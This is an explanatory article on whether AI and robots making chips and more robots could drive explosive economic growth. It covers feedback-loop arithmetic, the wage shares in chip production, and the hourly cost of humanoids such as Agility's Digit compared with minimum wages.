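# Robots that build AI hardware, and whether they would cause explosive economic growth

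## What is the loop between robots, chips and AI?

The chip production loop is a proposed cycle in which artificial intelligence (AI) and robots make more computer chips, the chips train and run more and better AI, and that AI directs more robots. People do much of the physical work in this cycle today, from digging ore to building factories. If robots could do all of it, machines could make more of every machine, including the ones that replace workers, and physical output might grow very fast. This outcome is usually called an industrial explosion. Some researchers calculate that output could double every year or so. Sceptics expect far lower growth because of slow equipment deliveries, tasks that nobody manages to automate, or politics.

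### One turn of the loop

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it does well on a vast collection of examples and practice tasks. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Running the finished model also takes chips, and each additional copy needs more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that more chips let a developer both run more copies and train a better model next time. Doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the number of copies the developer can run.

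The chips come from fabs, factories that build up circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced fabs rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

The robots in these scenarios come in many shapes, but industrial arms and humanoids come up constantly. Industrial arms usually stand in one place and weld, lift or assemble. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that these arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was expensive. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people and are meant to work in places and with tools designed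 for people. They have broadly the same parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors.

In one full turn of the loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials, build a fab and operate it. The fab makes chips, which train a better AI model and run more copies of it. The AI then designs better robots and directs more of them, and those robots start on the next fabs. This description follows *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI.

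### Better software, better chips, more chips

Forethought treats chip production as one of three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI works on training algorithms, training data and ways to get more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies like ASML, Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, so the same number of factories produces more powerful chips. The chip production loop increases the number of chips and is the only loop that requires robots.

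Each loop has a delay between the work and its benefits. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster. A new chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers have to fit it into their fabs and then produce a stock of the new chips. Making more chips than the existing fabs can handle requires building new fabs, which takes years.

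Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the same order, software first and chip production last. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have direct access to how their own staff work and can generate the data needed to automate it. Chip design also happens on computers, but specialists at other companies hold much of the know-how and pass it on from master to apprentice. Chip engineers also often need a physical experiment to test an idea. Chip production involves more varied work, covering mining, transport, construction and factory work along the whole supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

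Companies also have a commercial reason to start with software. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, said in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that better software gets more out of every chip a company already has, whereas a new chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve existing chips.

These are arguments about which kinds of work are easy to automate, and nobody can test the later steps yet. But the start of the sequence fits events so far. Binder reported in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

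Automating chip production would probably also bring the smallest speed-up at first, according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). New fabs take years to build, so early gains would be limited. The number of chips used for training may also already be growing fast by then, because developers are diverting chips from other uses, and robots would struggle to make it grow much faster. Once all available chips are used for training, however, only new fabs can add more.

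The boundaries between the loops are drawn partly for convenience. Within chip production, for example, assembling the final parts of a fab takes far less time than making the machines that make the machines that make EUV machines. Forethought doubts that the slowest step would set the pace for everything else. It argues that the quick steps would be automated first, and that the resulting AI progress would lead to inventions that shorten the slow ones. Much of the disagreement over speed is about whether this holds for heavy equipment and construction.

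### Robots that make robots

Robots could also make things other than chips. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a wider cycle in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. This cycle increases physical capacity of every kind, whereas the chip production loop improves AI. The wider cycle could continue even if AI stopped improving, as long as the AI was already good enough to run the machines.

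Each cycle would still feed the other. A growing industrial base would supply AI with chips and electricity. AI would also need the robots. 80,000 Hours argues that without them, extra AI eventually runs out of useful work and an additional chip earns less than it costs.

Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories that make parts for each other's machines and can together reproduce the set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, since most equipment today is designed for human operators. Later designs could abandon the human shape and work more efficiently.

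Forethought expects this industrial cycle to begin after AI has started to improve AI, and to run more slowly at first. One reason is that robot technology may improve more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robot technology, the guess is one to four years. Those ranges overlap, so a second reason seems stronger, which is that AI models can be copied faster than robots can be built. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, while a company with a perfect humanoid design would still need years to manufacture its first million or so.

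### Exponential and accelerating growth

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to double. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays the same, and accelerating (or "superexponential") if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose a country has 1,000 robots that build more robots. If growth is exponential, the number of robots doubles every 12 months. If growth is accelerating, the first doubling also takes 12 months, but the robots get easier to make, so each later doubling takes two months less than the one before.

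| Number of robots | Month reached, exponential | Month reached, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 24 | 22 |
| 8,000 | 36 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 48 | 36 |
| 32,000 | 60 | 40 |
| 64,000 | 72 | 42 |

At 4,000 robots the paths are only two months apart. At 64,000 the gap is two and a half years.

How a robot economy would grow depends on whether its technology improves. If the technology stays fixed and raw materials do not run out, twice as many robots and factories build twice as many new ones in the same time, so growth is exponential. This assumes what economists call constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input, including workers, doubles output. Constant returns do not produce rapid growth today because firms can reinvest their earnings in machines but cannot manufacture workers. Forethought calculates that if technology advances so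 that robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Its researchers think this acceleration is likely for both robots and chip production.

The made-up schedule in the table cannot continue past its last row, because the next doubling would take no time at all. Real accelerating growth has to ease off somewhere as well, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, offers a way to think about where. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time a feedback loop takes to go round once. The two are related by a formula:

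doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(growth factor per turn)

The stock of fabs and robots can double every year even if each turn of the chip production loop takes two years, as long as each turn quadruples the stock. The doubling time is then 2 ÷ log₂(4), or one year.

The generation time matters most for the extreme scenarios. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third half a year, and computing speed would reach infinity after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. If the loop always takes at least some minimum time, growth can still accelerate, but it cannot reach infinity by any fixed date.

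It seems very likely that there is a minimum generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes. The loops Ord considers take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a better training process, and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while generation times fall, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then plateau. Ord is writing about AI capability, but the same arithmetic applies to any feedback loop, including one made of fabs and robots, where each turn initially takes years.

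### What counts as explosive growth

The usual threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year in gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It comes from *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), published by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The threshold is a round number, ten times the roughly 3% a year that growth has averaged since 1900. At 30%, the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Davidson illustrates the difference with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950. With growth ten times as fast, it would have taken seven years.

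Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, instead call growth explosive when it is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, however low it is. Steady growth of 35% a year would therefore be explosive only on the 2021 definition, while growth that rose from 2% to 3% to 4% would be explosive only on the 2026 definition, at least for the time being.

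Gross world product measures the value of output, while an industrial explosion is a rapid increase in its quantity. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, arguing that goods would become exponentially cheaper once machines made everything. A yearly doubling of physical output would therefore not necessarily show up as 100% growth in the economic statistics.

Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented, but growth has sped up before. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses data in which the world economy's growth rate first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the older figures are very uncertain. One explanation is that new ideas, such as better farming methods, made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. That feedback weakened from about 1880, when people in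 richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson argues that AI able to replace human workers could restore the feedback, because extra output would again lead to more minds producing ideas. Other economists attribute the earlier speed-up to a one-off change around the industrial revolution, which would give less reason to expect a repeat.

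### Where the idea came from

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine would have to be organised to reproduce itself. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes an early version of his answer. A machine floats on a lake among an endless supply of loose parts: switches, girders, artificial hands, cutters, welders and sensors. It carries a tape with a complete description of itself. It follows this description to assemble a second machine from the parts, then copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine.

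*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in Tim Taylor's history of the field, credits this work with introducing the idea of a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose manufacturer. The chapter notes that the design left out energy and repair. The design also assumed that ready-made parts would float past the machine, but making the parts is most of the work in the chip production loop.

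The mathematician I. J. Good described the AI part of the loop in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". His argument was about designing the machines and did not address who would build them.

In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman described a scenario in which AI first exhausts the easy gains in software and then turns to chips and robots. Car factories switch to making robots, and human workers temporarily do manual work under AI instruction. Shulman estimated that a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take less than a year to produce an equal quantity of the same things, and that this time would later fall to months.

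In 2025 Forethought described the three AI loops and then, in *The Industrial Explosion*, the wider robot cycle, with a rough estimate of how quickly the number of robots could double. Later work is more quantitative. Binder takes official US records of what each industry buys from every other and applies von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. *How fast could robot production scale up?*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines factories and concludes that robot output cannot rise much above its current trend until new ones open.

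## What would change if factories needed no human wages or coordination?

A fully automated chip company would have no payroll and no staff to organise. A fab's own payroll is a small part of its costs, because most of the wages behind a chip go to people at other companies, who make the equipment and materials. Removing all of those wages would make chips much cheaper, but this would be a one-time reduction. The ability to build workers as well as machines would matter more, because companies could keep expanding without running out of people.

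### What a fab spends on its own staff

TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* report that producing everything the company sold in 2025 cost NT$1,528 billion (New Taiwan dollars). Pay and benefits for production staff made up NT$236 billion of that, or about 15%. Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment and buildings as they age, made up about 42%. TSMC spent NT$396 billion on all its staff, including researchers and managers, which was about 10% of its revenue. Roughly a quarter of this staff spending was a profit-sharing bonus, which grows in good years and so isn't purely a cost of getting the work done.

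Other estimates of the labour share are lower or hard to compare. *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, puts labour at less than 2% of the cost of a wafer and equipment at well over two-thirds. TSMC's own figure covers old production lines as well as new ones and includes bonuses, which may explain part of the gap. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* averages costs over the lifetime of a fab and attributes 25% to materials, about 35% to equipment, and 10–15% each to utilities and construction, which leaves 10–20% for maintenance and labour together. On any of these estimates, a fab spends far more on equipment than on its own workers.

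Moving a fab to a country with higher wages therefore raises its costs only a little. TechInsights puts the difference in labour costs between the United States and Taiwan at roughly 200%, yet calculates that TSMC pays less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona. But the equipment costs much the same in both places, so the comparison mostly reflects wages inside the fab and is little help in estimating what would happen if the equipment makers' wages disappeared too.

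### Wages in the price of equipment and materials

Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, and the fab spends $15 of that on its own staff, the same share as at TSMC, and the other $85 on suppliers. Suppose also that every supplier spends 30% of its income on staff and 50% on its own suppliers, and keeps 20% as profit. These supplier shares are made up to show how wages accumulate through the supply chain.

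| Company | Income | Wages | Profit | Paid to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab (costs only) | $100.00 | $15.00 | – | $85.00 |
| The fab's suppliers | $85.00 | $25.50 | $17.00 | $42.50 |
| Their suppliers | $42.50 | $12.75 | $8.50 | $21.25 |

Wages at the fab and two tiers of its suppliers account for $53.25 of the $100, more than three times the fab's payroll alone. Tracing the remaining $21.25 back to the mines would bring total wages to $66.

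That is close to the share of wages in the whole economy. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the podcast Clearer Thinking in April 2026 that about two-thirds of all output goes to pay labour. Forethought guesses that labour is very roughly half the cost of producing machines, factories and other physical capital.

Much of the saving would arrive late. ASML has already paid the people who built the EUV machines now in use, and TSMC will keep depreciating those machines whatever happens to wages. At first, an existing fab would save its own payroll and perhaps some of the cost of materials and maintenance. The full saving would come only with new fabs whose equipment was also made by robots.

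Chip buyers might not get all of the savings from eliminating human wages and coordination. TSMC's pre-tax profit was more than half its revenue in 2025, so the price of an advanced chip depends on how much competition TSMC faces as well as on what the chip costs to make.

### Cheaper workers or more workers

The third part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that robots and the computing to run them would cost about 8% of the wages they replaced. At that rate, about $5 of robot and computing costs would replace the $66 of wages in the example, and the chip would cost about $39 instead of $100. The same budget would buy two and a half times as many chips. This large fall in price couldn't be repeated, since hardly any wages would be left to remove.

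Lower wages also do not add workers. If everyone offered to work for nothing, costs would collapse, but output would barely rise because there would be no more people to staff a new fab. A company that could order as many robots as it liked, each costing exactly as much as the person it replaced, would not cut its costs. But it could double its fabs, machines and workforce together, sell the extra output and do the same again.

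A textbook model of the economy gives a sense of how much a fixed workforce matters. If two-thirds of output goes to labour, the usual formula is:

output = machines^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

Here "machines" stands for all physical capital, including buildings. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but doubling only the machines raises it by 26%, because the same people now have more equipment than they can use well. To double output with a fixed workforce, the economy would need eight times as many machines, and it would then have to replace eight times as many worn-out machines.

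One reason companies do not reinvest more today is that they cannot manufacture workers. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If companies could manufacture workers, a much larger share of output could go into expansion.

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy could double if it reinvested everything and ran its plants as intensively as today. It would double in 1.1 years if robots and computing were free, 1.2 years at the central estimate of their cost, and 2.1 years at ten times that cost. Expensive robots would slow growth, but an economy that could keep building them would still grow many times faster than one with a fixed workforce. The calculation assumes that robots can do every job, and it would fail if a few essential tasks still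 needed people and there were too few people to do them.

Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* puts the same change in historical context. For most of history, land was the scarce input, and there were plenty of people to work it. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input. If machines could reproduce labour, something else would become scarce instead.

### Running a factory without managing people

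Employing people costs more than their wages. Somebody has to supervise each shift, plan the work, explain unfinished jobs to the next shift and train new staff. Companies also need personnel departments and offices for the managers.

An AI planner could assign tasks directly to each robot, and robots could work past an eight-hour shift, although they would still need charging and repairs. A machine shop that closes at night would gain a lot from the longer hours, but a chip fab would gain less because it already runs around the clock.

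Training would probably change more. TechInsights cites an industry rule of thumb that the first fab at a new site, with a new and unskilled workforce, costs far more to build than usual. People at every new site have to learn the work themselves or from experienced colleagues, whereas AI models can share what they learn. 80,000 Hours imagines a company where every worker is a copy of whoever is best at the job and the chief executive can personally oversee all of them.

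Somebody first has to get the know-how into the AI. Much of it is tacit, meaning that skilled people use it without having written it down. An engineer may sense, for example, that a machine is about to drift out of adjustment. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning is not feasible because the necessary knowledge is scattered across the economy. Hitzig (2025), in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of AI, argues that powerful AI weakens this objection because it can record tacit knowledge and let a decision-maker process far more information. Experienced engineers may not want to help, though, because that knowledge is a large part of their value to their employer.

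The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates what companies would save by no longer accommodating people. Binder goes through the US records of what each industry buys and owns, and removes whatever exists only for human workers. The largest item removed is office and commercial buildings, followed by management and administrative services. Binder also takes 10% off the cost of vehicles with driver's cabs and factory buildings with bathrooms and locker rooms. He keeps some accounting, legal and consulting work, because an automated company would still need audits and have to decide where to invest.

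These cuts raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. The gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the gain from making workers reproducible. Binder is more confident in this adjustment than in the others in that part of the series, and with good reason, since a site without people doesn't need an office block.

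### People directed by AI

Better coordination could bring some gains before capable robots exist. In the first of Forethought's three stages of an industrial explosion, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and use the data to improve how whole factories run. On complicated projects, it would track everyone's progress and adjust the plan when things went wrong. Because this stage needs only better AI, it could in principle spread quickly. Forethought adds that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace, and that raising productivity this way might reduce workers' freedom.

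Forethought guesses that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. It gets there by multiplying three factors.

| Factor | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | Studies of how much output varies within a firm imply that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3x | Firms ahead of roughly 98% of others are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
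| More manual workers | about 2x | A guess at the effect of office workers moving into manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down. There is real evidence of a gap between average and excellent workers and firms today, but it doesn't show whether AI could close that gap. Instructions through an earpiece cannot make a worker's hands steadier, though they can correct bad technique or prevent a wasted trip across the factory.

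Forethought's estimate of a threefold gain for firms looks much too high beside the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder starts from US manufacturing data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from management practices, research, information technology and worker education, which AI could plausibly supply. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Closing a third of the gap would raise output by about 10–15%, and Binder assumes 10% outside manufacturing. Forethought's estimate is so much larger because Forethought compares the average firm with a rarer, more productive one and assumes that AI could close the whole gap.

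The factors also overlap. Worker education is one reason some plants do better than others, so multiplying a gain from better workers by a gain from better firms counts part of the improvement twice.

Extra workers add less output if they don't get extra machines to work with. In the textbook formula above, doubling both the number of workers and the productivity of each one, with the same machines, multiplies output by about 2.5 instead of four. Multiplying that by Forethought's threefold gain for firms gives about 7.5x, while using Binder's gain instead gives just under 3x. The gain in a chip fab would probably be smaller than either, because the speed of the machines limits how many wafers the fab can process, regardless of the number of workers.

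Forethought is more cautious when it applies the first two factors to building robots. Multiplied together, they would make the number of robots double six times as fast. Forethought calls this aggressive in a footnote, because new factories are hard to build quickly, and assumes a speed-up of two to four times instead.

The estimate may be too low. David Manheim objected that Forethought assumes a bell-shaped distribution of worker quality, with few people far above the average. He thinks the best workers are likely to be many times better than this implies, in which case AI direction could achieve much more. A study that Forethought cites offers some support, as it found that workers three standard deviations above the middle were about 25 times as productive. Such extremes seem more likely in jobs that depend on judgement, which AI could supply, than in lifting or assembly. The gains could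 also be larger in poor countries, where many people work in badly run firms, although weak institutions might hold back an AI-run firm too.

With today's machines, a three- to eightfold increase in output seems more defensible than a tenfold one, and the lower end seems more likely. Even a tenfold increase would be a one-time rise, because there are limits to how well and how long people can work, and the supply of office workers who could switch to manual jobs would run out.

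### Dealing with other companies

A better workforce would do much less to ease coordination between companies. Thousands of firms contribute to an advanced chip, and TSMC's accounts describe some of the agreements that hold the supply chain together. At the end of 2025, TSMC held NT$190 billion that customers had paid to reserve production capacity. It had signed long-term contracts for materials, equipment, maintenance and energy that set quantities and prices. TSMC and the chip company NXP had promised to buy at least 70% of the capacity of their jointly owned fab in Singapore. Subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, Japan and China had taken government grants that committed them to construction timelines. Two companies had also accused TSMC and its customers of infringing five US patents.

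These arrangements exist because the companies have different owners, who want different things and do not fully trust each other, not because TSMC's workers are slow or badly managed. A customer's deposit protects TSMC if the customer later changes its mind. A supplier keeps its methods secret so that rivals can't copy them, and would do so even if robots carried them out.

AI could speed up negotiations by drafting contracts in minutes and comparing thousands of offers, but finding out what the other side wants to hide is harder. One reader, commenting on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, points out that prices help the economy calculate where resources should go and also get people to reveal what they want and what they would accept. AI might do the calculating better than a market does. But a supplier with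 spare capacity has a reason to hide it while negotiating, and would have its own AI to help.

The reader suggests that this problem would largely disappear if a single AI system, or several with identical goals, ran every company involved. Hitzig's argument also implies that central control would become more efficient, which would give companies a reason to merge. But the owners would have to agree to sell, and governments would have to let them. Many governments now consider chipmaking a national security matter, so a merger of the whole supply chain seems unlikely without major political change.

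Calculations of how fast an automated economy could grow mostly leave out these frictions. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts the three months it takes to make a large power transformer but not the years a buyer may wait for one. Its fastest scenarios also assume no regulatory or administrative delays. Suppliers could shorten the queues by building more factories, but each would decide for itself, and some might prefer to limit supply and keep prices high.

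## When would a robot cost less per hour than the minimum wage?

A robot that could do ordinary physical work for less than the minimum wage would sell in very large numbers. Humanoids still cost much more than that. Digit, which the American company Agility Robotics leases to warehouses and factories, costs about $17 an hour if it works 120 hours a week, while the US federal minimum wage is $7.25. At the robot prices analysts forecast for the early 2030s, the cost could drop below $7.25, but only if the robots worked nearly as fast as people and seldom needed help.

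### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A robot that takes two hours over a one-hour job really costs twice its hourly rate. A fair comparison with wages therefore uses the human-equivalent hour, which is the robot time needed to do what a person does in one hour, allowing for slower work and failures. Its cost is:

cost = [P × (1/L + m) ÷ H + e + a + w/n] ÷ s

The table explains the symbols and works through two made-up robots.

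| Symbol | Meaning | $100,000 robot | $20,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Price | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| L | Life in years | 3 | 3 |
| m | Yearly maintenance, as a share of the price | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| H | Hours worked a year | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| e | Electricity per hour | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| a | AI computing per hour | $1 | $1 |
| w | Supervisor's hourly wage | $30 | $30 |
| n | Robots per supervisor | 10 | 10 |
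| | **Cost at human speed (s = 1)** | **$20.61** | **$6.24** |
| | **Cost at half speed (s = 0.5)** | **$41.23** | **$12.48** |

The $100,000 robot depreciates by a third of its price each year and needs about another third in maintenance, roughly $66,300 in all. Over 4,000 hours, or two shifts on weekdays, that comes to $16.58 an hour. Electricity, AI and a tenth of a supervisor add $4.03. The total is then divided by s, the robot's output relative to a human's. A robot has an s of 0.5 if it works at half human speed, or at full speed but has to redo half of its work. The formula leaves out installation and interest, so the true cost would be somewhat higher.

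At human speed, the $20,000 robot costs about a dollar less per hour than the federal minimum wage. Below 86% of human speed, it costs more than that wage for the same amount of work. At half speed, it would still cost less than the minimum wage in California ($16.90 in 2026) or Washington state ($17.13). The $100,000 robot costs more than any of these wages even at human speed.

Factories usually pay far more than the minimum, however. Live in the Future, a technology website, calculates that an average US manufacturing employee costs about $50 an hour with benefits. Robots could therefore replace many American factory workers before they undercut the minimum wage. Chinese factory wages are much harder to undercut, at about $7 an hour by the same website's rough estimate. But if the robot's supervisor also earned $7 an hour, the $20,000 robot would cost about $3.90 an hour at human speed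 and $7.90 at half speed.

### What humanoids cost in late 2026

Retail prices range from about $19,000 to more than $100,000, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026). The bottom of that range matches the $20,000 robot in the table, but a low price doesn't mean the robot can do a job. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), from an investment site, cites an estimate by the robotics founder Alex Zhou that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were doing actual work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

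Agility has published the most about what a working humanoid costs, because it had to file accounts before joining the stock market in November 2026. The figures are covered in *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The next Digit will cost about $200,000 to buy, $20,000 to install and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or $400,000 over five years. Agility plans on 120 hours of work a week, or 31,000 hours in total, which gives about $13 an hour. Minevich and Chaddha (2026) point out in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* that the cost is $40 an hour if the robot works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year.

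Agility also told investors that a buyer would recover the robot's $200,000 price in 1.1 years. It based this on replacing workers who cost $30.50 an hour, and left out installation, software and maintenance. Including those costs raises the payback time to about 1.4 years. Both estimates assume that Digit replaces a person for all 120 hours a week.

Most customers so far lease the robot instead, for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 setup fee. That comes to about $17 an hour if the robot works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, and $51 an hour if it works 40 hours a week, according to *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026). A leased Digit becomes cheaper than Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour for a worker at about 68 hours a week.

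Running Digit for more hours would not be enough to bring its hourly cost down to the federal minimum wage. Even if it ran every hour of the year, it would cost about $12 an hour if leased and $9 an hour if bought. To match California's minimum wage, Digit would have to work 91 hours a week if bought and 122 hours a week if leased. These figures assume that Digit gets as much done as a person and needs no supervisor.

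Longer working hours are at least becoming possible. The fourth-generation Digit could work at most 16 hours a day because it spent so long charging. The fifth generation runs for only 90 minutes at a time but recharges in nine minutes, which allows about 21 hours of work a day. These details come from *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost.

The parts for a Digit robot cost $125,000 in the fourth generation and $150,000 in the fifth, which has extra sensors and safety computers. Agility expects the parts to cost $75,000 per robot once it makes 1,000 robots a year, and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between those two volumes, the forecast cost falls by about 24% with each doubling of yearly output.

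Customers might not see much of this saving. In the financial model that TMTPost describes, Agility's profit margin on each robot rises from about 50% to 75% as parts get cheaper, while the customer still pays roughly $500,000 over five years. Robot labour would get cheaper only if competition forced prices down, and Agility has many competitors.

### Could a robot work for less than a dollar an hour?

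Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) that a humanoid robot would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and plausibly less than $0.20. He called these order-of-magnitude estimates.

Todd starts with a $100,000 robot and assumes an experience curve like solar power's, with the cost falling 20% each time cumulative production doubles. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in cumulative production, would cut the price to about $10,000. A humanoid also contains about a tenth as much material as a car, which might eventually allow another tenfold reduction. Todd then doubles the result to $2,000, in case the parts for fine movement stay expensive.

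A robot that runs around the clock for three years works about 26,000 hours. The hardware would cost $0.40 an hour for a $10,000 robot and $0.08 an hour for a $2,000 one, and maintenance roughly doubles both figures. Electricity adds $0.03 an hour, because Tesla's Optimus humanoid draws about 0.3 kilowatts and American electricity costs about $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

The AI was the largest cost at the start. Todd supposes a robot might process 180,000 tokens, or fragments of text and images, an hour. That would have cost about $10 with o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Todd expects the cost to fall threefold each year, which would bring it to one or two cents after six years.

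The arithmetic is correct. With these numbers, if the robot works at human speed without supervision, the formula above gives $0.80 an hour for the $10,000 robot and just under $0.20 for the $2,000 one. The inputs are much less certain, and Todd notes that costs in other industries have fallen by anywhere from 5% to 40% per doubling. After ten doublings, the robot would cost $60,000 at a 5% rate and about $600 at a 40% rate.

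Updating the estimates to late 2026 changes the AI cost most. Todd's threefold yearly decline would put it at about $1.25 an hour by December 2026. If it only halved each year, as Live in the Future reports for the AI models that run robots, it would be about $2.70. Both projections depend on a guess about how many tokens a robot needs. Some of the AI cost may also have moved into the price of the robot. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that Digit, for example, uses Nvidia's Thor platform.

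Hardware prices have changed less clearly. Todd's figure of $100,000 is still within the range of retail prices, and Digit costs twice as much. A $100,000 robot that worked around the clock with AI at $1.25 an hour would cost $8.85 an hour. It would match the federal minimum wage if its price fell to about $79,000. A $19,000 robot would already cost less than $3 an hour.

Nobody is replacing minimum-wage workers with $19,000 humanoids on a large scale, so price is clearly not the main obstacle. Todd's figures are for a robot that works without breaks or supervision and does everything as fast as a person. Todd says the robots of early 2025 could not do this and barely had the dexterity of a toddler. One supervisor for every ten robots would add $3 an hour per robot, far more than all the other costs of the $2,000 robot combined. One person would have to supervise 600 robots to bring that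 down to $0.05 an hour.

### Forecasts from banks and consultants

The investment bank William Blair expects the price of a humanoid to fall from $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000 as production grows, and its operating cost to drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. Under the assumptions used for the $20,000 robot in the table, those prices would give about $6.20 to $7.40 an hour at human speed and $12.50 to $14.70 at half speed. Robots would therefore have to work at roughly two-thirds of human speed or better to cost less than $10 an hour. Even if the forecast is right, the cost could take longer to fall below the federal minimum wage, which is lower than $10.

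*Humanoid robots* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, projects that a humanoid robot will cost $2 an hour, but acknowledges that humanoids have very few productive uses today. Commentators disagree about what the $2 covers. Minevich and Chaddha say that it covers energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance but not the robot. Rojas adds depreciation but also says that the purchase is excluded, which is contradictory because depreciation already covers the purchase price. If the $2 leaves out the robot, it is only part of the cost of an hour's work.

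JPMorgan estimates the hourly cost of a humanoid robot at $10 to $12, according to Minevich and Chaddha. The bank also estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to do the work of one person, which would double the cost of replacing an hour of human work unless the first estimate already accounts for this.

William Blair writes for investors and Roland Berger advises manufacturers, so both stand to gain from interest in humanoids. Their forecasts could still be right, but neither firm has shown a customer who pays such a price today. William Blair's number is more useful because it includes a price and a rough date that anyone can check.

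### How much work do paid robots get done?

Nobody has published enough about a commercial humanoid to fill in the whole formula. Huxiu looked for a project that disclosed the cost of the robots, the hours worked, the human interventions and the money saved, and found none that disclosed all four. Partial records still give some idea of each variable.

The longest-running paid deployment is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO has used Digit robots since 2024. By November 2025, the robots had moved 100,000 totes, the plastic boxes that carry goods around a warehouse. Agility reports that Digit handled about 98% of them correctly while on task. TMTPost calculates that the whole site averaged about 196 totes a day, which one person could move in a single shift.

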